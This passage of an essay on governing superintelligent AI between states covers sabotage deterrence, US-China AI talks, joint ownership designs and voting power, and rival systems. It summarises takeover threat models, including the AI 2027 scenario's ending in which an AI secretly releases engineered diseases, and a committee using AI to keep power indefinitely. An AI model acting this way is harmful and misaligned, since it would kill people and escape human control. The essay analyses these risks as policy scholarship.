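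Sabotage is attractive because a power loses much less by it than by going to war. In the worked example, an act of sabotage that kept A's chance of winning at 0.6 would make peace worth 5.5 minus whatever A lost by carrying it out. A would prefer sabotage to war as long as that loss was less than 0.5, and it would not have to believe anything B said.

Critics doubt that MAIM's threat of sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), and David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. A threat deters only if both sides know which actions would trigger the penalty, can see when someone takes them, and believe that the penalty would follow and would hurt. Nuclear deterrence mostly meets these conditions, because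 a missile attack is unmistakable and the victim retaliates afterwards. MAIM requires a state to act beforehand, based on its spies' estimate of how far a rival's software has come. A state that underestimates this progress will act too late, and one that overestimates it will attack a nuclear power over an ordinary commercial project.

Rendall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme. Bombing data centres might be enough, but sabotage would no longer be cheap, and the victim might treat it as the start of a war.

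MAIM has a further weakness in the network-defence case. A's easiest way to sabotage B's project is through flaws in the software of B's data centres, and C's system finds and repairs such flaws. Once B controls that system, A may no longer be able to carry out its threat, so A is again under pressure to strike first, before the handover. MAIM can be stable only if each state leaves its own projects open to attack, but a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to protect them.

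### Whether there is a race to stop

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race and win. He reasoned that a comfortable lead would let it slow down for safety work at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. In the example, A would do nothing as its chances fell to 0.1. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants this.

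Their own case against racing rests on three dangers: a state may lose the race, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of the AI. A race leaves less time, money and staff for research into making AI do what people intend, and it makes rivals less willing to cooperate on that research. They quote a warning from the proposers of MAIM that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. That risk would change the calculation in the example, since the winner might not get the prize. It does not remove the commitment problem, because a state could be convinced that racing was mad and still not trust its rival to stop.

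Rendall and colleagues doubt, however, that the United States and China are in a full race yet. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of such a race. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. A lack of public signs is weak evidence about a state that keeps secrets. But if each side wrongly believes that the other is racing, part of the problem is a lack of information, which talking can help to correct.

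### The US-China talks

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). That month he also led the American side in AI talks with China.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration. Its staff were generalist diplomats and security officials, and no institution with both technical skill and authority over the strongest models backed them. Neither country has such an institution. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation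 (CAISI) can test models but cannot stop their release, and China has no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of its strongest models. A president's promise may therefore fail even if he makes it in good faith, because nobody below him can carry it out.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Chinese state television later aired what many took to be Beijing's conditions. The United States would have to separate real security threats from technological competition and show that any rules also bound its own companies. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

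After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round was set for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks.

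Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

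The military understanding is the most specific of these, but it would be very hard to verify because neither side can see into the other's command centres. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approved each recommendation within two seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. Each state has its own reasons to keep people in command, which makes the promise easier to keep in peacetime. The promise would be most needed in a war, but it would also be weakest then, because whichever side dropped the human check first might gain speed.

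The competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. By sharing information through an incident channel, the two sides can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack without giving up any of these competitive efforts.

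### Acting separately

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably impossible for now. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to compare threats and testing methods. They could learn whether the other side understood a risk and had worked on it, without having to trust its intentions. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other has given up on safety to win.

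*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that governments are already converging, without a treaty, on the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a similar threshold. Several governments also want developers to test such models before release and report serious incidents quickly. But the American tests are voluntary and the bill is only a draft, so governments agree more about the dangers than about binding obligations.

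A state has most reason to act on its own when it gains from its rival's safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China both publish their research on controlling AI. It argues that the United States could gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese models might become safer. It also thinks the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to take part, since a rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule.

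Separate rules can leave gaps. According to the same report, the voluntary US framework exempts Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so these models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do.

Sheehan also insists that safety must not be traded, for example by China offering more of it in return for computer chips. He argues that a government that makes its systems safer only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. That is a good reason to keep safety research out of trade deals, but doing so also rules out rewarding restraint in advance, one of the few ways to make it worthwhile to a state that would otherwise refuse. He accepts that his approach may not be enough. If B took command of C's system, B would test it carefully for its own sake, to make sure it never shut down B's power stations by mistake. Those tests would not reduce A's fear that B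 might one day order the system to shut down A's power stations.

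## One system run by a joint institution

A and B could also take over the system from C and own it through a joint institution. They would vote on what the system may do, and a staff that answers to both would run it day to day. A would no longer have to rely on B's promise to use the system only for repairs, because B would need to win a vote before ordering an attack on A's power grid. A's safety would depend on the institution's voting rules and on whether the country with the data centres would respect the result of a vote.

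### The atomic authority of 1946

Diplomats tried to set up such a body for atomic energy. In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, concluded that inspectors alone could not keep national atomic programmes peaceful, because much of the work towards a bomb looks the same as work towards a power station. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the committee's Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed making an international Atomic Development Authority the sole owner of the technology, rather than outlawing nuclear weapons.

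The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, the Authority has three exclusive powers:

- It would bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control.
- It would manage every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and would own what the plants produced.
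- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, because a body that fell behind the science could not recognise misuse.

States could still run research reactors under licence. Baruch argued that exclusive ownership would make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be evidence of a breach, whatever its owner claimed it was for. The same rule would help with C's system, where preparing a repair looks just like preparing an attack. Inspectors would only have to find out whether a second system existed, without judging anyone's purpose.

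The talks broke down over two questions, one of which was the veto. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block a penalty, but Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for debate. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the clause as "unrealistic". Most members of the commission were friendly to Washington, so the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted, and without a veto it would have had to accept any punishment the majority chose.

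The other question was who would disarm first. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the system of control was working, and hand over its knowledge in stages. Within a week, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets held that no negotiation could be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce the others, and neither side changed its position in six months. The plan failed when the Soviet Union abstained in the commission's vote at the end of December, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

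The Baruch Plan might have failed even on different terms. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. This makes the plan's failure weaker evidence against joint ownership. But the dispute over who should act first was a commitment problem that could also arise over AI. If C's system were located in A, A would want a working institution before it gave up command, and B would not trust an institution that A had designed while A could still shut down B's power stations.

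### Who would own what

Several recent proposals would put AI under some form of joint control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to companies but open their shares to investors everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a US-China Executive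 Council that would govern a halt to AI development rather than run a shared system.

| Design | Owner | Who decides | Powers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and private investors, with 52% for the US | Members, by votes in proportion to equity | Hires companies to build AGI, and must approve any other training run above 10²⁷ operations | Gain access and some equity if they stay out of frontier training, and otherwise lose all AI-related trade |
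| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | Washington, after consulting the others | Trains the largest models, with first call on the best chips | Rivals such as China stay out |
| Multinational consortium | Signatory states | Signatory states collectively | Is the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI | Must not develop it, and signatories share the benefits |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Company boards, within a government's rules | Companies develop AGI | Anyone may invest |
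| US-China council | No shared system | Both governments, by consensus | Bans training above 10²⁴ operations and monitors AI chips | Get no AI chips, and face sanctions or disruption if they pursue superintelligence |

People often call such projects a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state has one vote. Belfield accepts the comparison on cost. European countries founded CERN because accelerators had become too expensive for any of them to build alone, and he estimated that the largest AI training run might require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. But rivals can share CERN's work because it has little military use. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who got technology and contracts according to what they paid, though he admits that the programme became notorious for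 delays and overspending. Other authors still hope for something closer to universal membership. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, describes one AGI under an agency jointly supported by the United Nations, the engineers' association IEEE, and a coalition of governments and companies.

Intelsat is the best historical evidence that a leading power might share control of something it could have built alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had a large technical lead in the early 1960s and faced no serious foreign pressure to share. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and it needed ground stations abroad. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States began with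 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, the US share could not exceed 40%.

Intelsat's satellites carried telephone calls and television, which gave nobody the power to take over a country, so its members had far less to fear from one another than the members of an AGI project would. Militaries also built their own satellite systems. But the United States depends on its allies more in AI than it did in space. Forethought points to the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, which nobody can yet replace in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to sell unless they got a say in the project.

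Forethought sees two main benefits in its design: a monopoly on AGI, which would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it, and limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. To get ahead of rivals, the project would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, which would bring AGI closer. Forethought openly accepts this in exchange for managing AGI's arrival better, but it would be a bad trade if the members used their lead to press ahead instead of slowing down.

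Bostrom's design requires much less of governments. It could start sooner than a new treaty organisation because it relies on company shares and existing property rights, which *open global investment comparisons and critique* describes as well tested in practice. Foreign governments could also buy shares, which would spread the profits widely. But shareholders only elect directors and collect dividends. They do not give the company's AI its orders, so most of the control would stay with the company and its government. If B owned 20% of C, it would receive a fifth of any profit C distributed, while A, where C has its offices, would still write the rules and could close C down.

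### Shares are not power

Voting shares can mislead in a similar way. Suppose A has 50 votes in the joint body, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. A can pass a motion with the support of either B or C, but B and C can't pass one without A. B therefore has no more voting power than C, even though it has almost as many votes as A.

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by how often that voter can change the result. A member is critical to a group with enough votes to win if the group would lose without that member. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

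| Group that can win | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A has three of the five marks, so its index is 3/5, while B and C have 1/5 each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because A needs one partner, which can be either B or C.

Now suppose a motion needs 67 votes. A and C together no longer have enough, so the only winning groups are A with B and all three together. Both groups lose if either A or B leaves. A and B then have 1/2 each, and C has 0 because its vote can never affect the outcome.

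A member of a joint institution can have a vote that never affects the outcome. In the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958, Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 votes, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had either 2 or 4 votes and their total was always even.

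In the Intelsat for AGI, the United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so it could decide them alone (its index is 1 and every other member's is 0). Forethought intends this so that Washington will accept the project and the project can act quickly. Allies would have a say only on major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which principles it must follow. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the votes between them, which with the United States' share makes 67%, just over the two-thirds required.

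That arithmetic can change as the project sells equity. Companies may buy from a pool of 23%, but their equity carries no votes. If they bought the whole pool and the project counted only the votes that countries held, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then reach two-thirds alone, and the only remaining check would be the founders' agreement. The proposal's summary requires that agreement, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, so under the treaty as drafted the allies could join a project in which they had no power. Forethought expects many of its specifics to be wrong, and adding a sentence to the treaty would fix this one.

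The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely and doesn't account for who writes the agenda. It also doesn't measure influence outside the vote. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, although the United States could have outvoted the others on many of them. The index gives the allies in Belfield's partnership no power, since the United States makes the decisions. But Belfield expects them to have influence because they could complain or withdraw their money, chips and researchers.

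### A committee that can read every log

AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders that takes charge of the most advanced AI in the United States. Its members must jointly approve changes to the AI's specification, the document that sets out its goals and limits, and each can read the logs of the instructions anyone has given it. These rules are meant to stop one member from secretly making the AI loyal to himself.

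The safeguards would do less against a majority of the committee. Suppose it has ten members and six can approve a change. The six could amend the specification so that orders from the other four no longer counted. They could also have the AI search the four members' private messages for blackmail material, or vote to close the logs. The four would see most of this happening, since they could read the logs until that vote. That would help if they could warn a court or legislature with the power to intervene, but much less if the police and army already relied on the same AI.

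The institution could require all ten members to sign any change to the specification, the logs, the membership or the voting rule. A majority could then no longer use the rules to expel the minority. But any single member could block an urgent correction to a dangerous flaw in the AI, or demand a favour in return for signing. A compromise would let a few members impose temporary restrictions but require all ten to approve any new powers.

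Even requiring all ten members to agree would not protect people outside the committee. The members could agree to rule the country together, and every log would record that they had followed the procedure. The scenario discusses this danger, including what would follow if the committee used its superintelligent AI to keep power indefinitely. The danger would be smaller if an elected legislature appointed the members and could replace them, provided that the AI would obey the new members and not the old ones.

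### When the members cannot agree

The usual complaint against joint bodies is that they deadlock, and the Baruch negotiations support it. Belfield considers three voting systems: consensus, one vote for each state, and votes that partly depend on contributions. He concludes that all of them risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thinks the United States would more likely keep the power to decide. That would avoid deadlock, but it would be close to sole control by one government.

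Intelsat's founders adopted a less drastic way to resolve deadlock. If members had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the United States needed only 8.5% of the vote from other members, instead of 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a satellite launch but not block it indefinitely. The United States still had to win support from other members.

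The harm a deadlock does depends on which rules apply while it lasts. In the US-China draft, the ban on large training runs stays in force if the two governments cannot agree to change it. Scher and colleagues also let the head of the council's technical body change the limits immediately in a security emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. A training run between the two limits, 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. If either refuses, the run does not go ahead, which fits the agreement's purpose of halting AI development.

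A joint body that runs a working system has no safe default when its members can't agree. Suppose C's system detects an attack on B's banks, the repair requires a rule change, and A's delegates withhold their votes. If the system does nothing without a vote, A can harm B by not voting. If it acts without one, its staff has in effect taken over the decision. The members could avoid many such cases by agreeing on the rules for repairs beforehand and voting only to change them, but they would still disagree about new kinds of attack that no rule covers.

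### The country with the machines

A state that hosts the data centres can ignore a vote it loses. Forethought's design would put half the computing on US territory, and Belfield's would have American security services guard clusters inside the United States. US allies have reason to worry. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States afterwards denied them access to the atomic bomb.

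Forethought proposes two defences. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. The second defence depends more on cryptography than on trust. Stopping a system can badly hurt those who rely on it, as the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models showed, so if any one leader could use the kill switches, each of nine governments could threaten to cut off the other eight. Requiring several leaders to act together might give a host that had moved its troops into the data centres time to disconnect the switches.

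Baruch wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread around the world, and members could spread data centres in the same way. Belfield warns that this would be less efficient and make security and monitoring harder. In one experiment he cites, a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the members could train it in one country and run it in several, although the training site would still be the natural place to steal a copy.

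Allies could also threaten to leave, which gives them some leverage before the system exists. They could refuse to sell chip-making machines to the United States, or pool their chips, researchers and electricity in a rival project. Belfield calls that a distant second best for them, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China. The host would need the allies less once it had enough chips and a finished system, so the allies would have to secure their kill switches and votes at the start.

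### Everyone outside

A joint institution that its members trusted could still serve them at everyone else's expense. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. If so, the rest of the world might have as much to fear from nine governments sharing such a system as from one government controlling it.

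Under Forethought's treaty, non-member countries would be "in good standing" if they did not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Those countries would receive part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought has in mind AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, so this would amount to an embargo on most of a modern economy. The members would also decide who was in good standing. They could vote to withdraw benefits from a country that displeased them, and that country would have little or no say. It also could not enforce the promise about sovereignty against a body that controlled superintelligence.

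Belfield thinks a partnership would frighten outsiders less than a purely American project. A leader who planned a surprise attack would have to persuade allies and companies, which would be hard to do in secret. The partnership would also have to produce risk assessments for its own members, and could show rivals edited versions. This is an advantage if the partnership needs the allies' agreement to act. If it only has to consult them, Washington could tell them late or not at all, and a nervous Chinese government would know that.

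Excluded countries would not have consented to the plan. Forethought proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought concedes that this choice is unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision. Taiwan is not a founder, despite its chip industry, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later. The treaty reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 0.9%. A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to invest money to get one.

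A better reply is that an institution that starts with few members can admit more later. The United States kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first Intelsat talks, partly because they would have wanted one vote for each nation. But the interim agreement provided for a permanent one open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, and the American share of votes later fell. Forethought's proposed treaty similarly requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

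The cases differ in who gains from waiting. In 1964 everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could look forward to a stronger position in the second negotiation. AGI might instead widen its builder's lead, as Forethought acknowledges. Five years after AGI, the excluded countries might have nothing the members needed, so the members would have little reason to give up votes. A promise to renegotiate is therefore most useful if the treaty also specifies what happens when talks fail, for example that the leading member's votes automatically fall to a fixed share.

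The US-China draft would bind outsiders even more tightly, since its members would try to stop superintelligence projects everywhere. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that one such project could kill people in every country, none of whom had consented to the risk. That argument is stronger for a ban than for a shared system, because a ban does not give its enforcers a superintelligence. The draft would still privilege its members, though. Only they could own large numbers of AI chips, and the two governments on the council could invite others to debate without giving them a vote.

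### Whom the public would trust

Surveys offer some evidence about whom people distrust to control AI, but little about joint control. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median shares expressing trust were 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU is made up of many states, so its lead over the United States and China is mildly encouraging for joint institutions. But nine of the 25 countries are EU members, and regulating how others use AI is different from running a powerful AI system.

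Most Americans don't have much trust in companies to use AI responsibly either. In a May 2025 Gallup and Bentley University survey of about 3,000 American adults, 31% said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to do so, up from 21% two years earlier.

An older survey was closer to the question of who should control the technology. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had the pollster YouGov ask 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in different groups to develop AI in the public's best interests. Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies. The survey predates ChatGPT by four years, and people in B might rate the US military differently.

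## Several rival systems in place of one

A and B could also give up on a common system and each build their own, as could other countries and companies. Each owner could then act without the others' consent. A could attack B's power grid without first winning a vote, as it would have to in a joint institution. It would hold back only because B's system has probably repaired the flaws that an attack would use, and because B could hit back. This arrangement would fail if one owner attacked and got through, rather than through the disagreement among members that makes joint institutions fail.

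The argument for rival systems comes from international politics, where a balance of power exists if no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. Applied to AI, it has three premises:

1. The systems are near equals, so none can overpower the others.
2. Defence can keep up with attack, so having a system about as good as the attacker's is enough protection.
3. The owners do not combine against everyone else, and neither do their systems.

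If all three conditions are met, nobody has to trust any of the holders. If the first is not met, the leader ends up with nearly sole control. If the second is not met, each additional holder is another danger.

### Many systems under checks and balances

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue against trying to build a single AGI with the right goals. They are replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that the first AGI might suddenly take over the world, so that the outcome would depend entirely on the goal its makers had given it. They reason that makers skilled enough to give it the right goal could instead release many AGIs that serve different owners and keep one another in check. Nobody would then have to settle what humanity wants before AGI arrived. They see a similar aim in the US Constitution, whose drafters set out to prevent tyranny rather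 than to design the best possible government, even though this made decisions slower.

The three also claim that the world has already tested this arrangement, because states and large corporations are more intelligent than any one person and mostly deal with one another peacefully. But states and corporations consist of people who can refuse to cooperate, and replacing those people with AI workers and soldiers would remove that check.

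Two of their concessions weaken the first premise. They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a gradual one, in which many AGIs would develop side by side. They also admit that the first side able to deploy a shared defence against weapons built atom by atom might attack before the others were ready. Even peaceful states might strike first out of fear, and the three see "no simple answer" to this.

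The gap between rivals also depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one developer is six months behind another, and a single number measures how capable each system is. If that number doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI speeds up its own development until the number doubles every two months, the same six-month lead makes the leader's system 8 times as capable.

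Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea of how far control has already spread. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of AI 2027, guessed that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in six to twelve months if trends held. He wrote this in the second half of 2026, after Fable 5 came out in June, so his guess implies a lag of at least half a year and perhaps more than a year.

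Anyone who downloads such a model and has the chips to run it can give it orders, retrain it and remove its safeguards. But most open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies. The latest cost over $100 million to train, and Alexander doubts that anyone would give away a model that cost $10 billion. A shorter lag would bring the holders closer to equality, but it would also give operators of power grids and banks less time to repair their software before everyone had the means to attack it.

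### The risk from twenty holders

The main objection to spreading control is that more holders mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose 20 governments and companies each have a system that could black out a continent, and each has a 1% chance per year of misusing it catastrophically, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over ten years it is about 87%, compared with just under 10% for a single holder with the same yearly risk.

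The calculation leaves out defence. If the other holders can stop some of the attacks, the risk falls:

| Share of attacks that the others stop | Yearly chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Half | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 95% | 1% |

So the others would have to stop 19 out of 20 attacks just to make twenty holders as safe as one. But that comparison understates the risk from a single holder, who has less reason to behave without rivals. If a sole holder's risk of misuse were above 18% a year, twenty holders would be safer even if they stopped no attacks. A sole holder's misuse could also be permanent, since nobody would be left to reverse it.

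The holders may not be independent either. If all 20 ran copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, the yearly chance of any misuse could be as low as 1%, but when it happened all 20 systems would fail together, leaving no defenders. Rivals therefore protect one another better if they build their systems separately.

In 2019, Bostrom made a more general version of the objection, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nuclear bombs require rare materials and large plants, so most people can't make them. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but among billions a few would be enough. If research goes on long enough, it may produce something as destructive and easy to use, and civilisation would then probably survive only with much stronger policing and global governance.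 In an extreme version of this policing, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to check.

This is a reason not to have 20 holders, and a much stronger reason not to let millions of people download a model. But whoever ran the surveillance would have the kind of power that makes sole control dangerous.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people can make the world less vulnerable without putting anyone in charge of it. *d/acc* (2025) sets out his programme, whose name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Developers would favour technologies that protect people over those that harm them, and would avoid defences that give more power to a central authority. Buterin does not think spreading AI widely is enough alone, because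 where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power.

He applied this to AI 2027 in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In that scenario's worst ending, an AI infects almost everyone with engineered diseases before anybody notices. Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection within hours by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would then spread to fewer than one on average, and would die out. The factors are rough guesses and assume that most buildings have the equipment. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, as the scenario supposes, the second strongest can install filters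 and sensors. The defences need not be perfect, because a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an attack.

Buterin is also hopeful about software, though he admits he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts. He expects a tool that only attackers have to find many flaws in the short run. Once software makers have equally good tools, they can find the flaws before release, leaving attackers few to use. Peterson and colleagues offer some support, since a program with a mathematical proof of security stays secure however clever the attacker is, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Their example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which withstood a full simulated attack. But the proof assumes that the chip underneath has no hidden trapdoor, and they report that companies rarely adopt a security measure that slows their software by even 3%.

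So B would need more than a system as good as A's. B's engineers would also have to install patches before A exploited the flaws, and Anthropic's partners have already found that patching flaws takes longer than finding them.

Attackers have other advantages. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI does not, and that an attacker who wins decisively in a single field, such as biology, can break the whole defence. Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities must not all be puppets of the leading AI, that AI must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody tries to resist. All three become harder to meet as the leading AI pulls ahead, so the second premise depends partly on the first. Buterin accepts this and supports slowing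 the development of superintelligence. If milder rules proved too weak, he would want hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

### Plan A

In July 2026, six researchers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, proposed keeping the rivals close by agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario of what they think should happen, not a forecast. The United States and China slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander, who wrote some passages of it, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

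1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments can restrict sales to licensed customers and send inspectors.
2. They locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
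3. They move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to develop, shows each government what the other is running.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it at the same pace in both countries. Companies must publish their research but can keep their model weights, so others with enough chips can catch up.
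5. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at the level of the best human experts, and set those AIs to work on making stronger ones safe.

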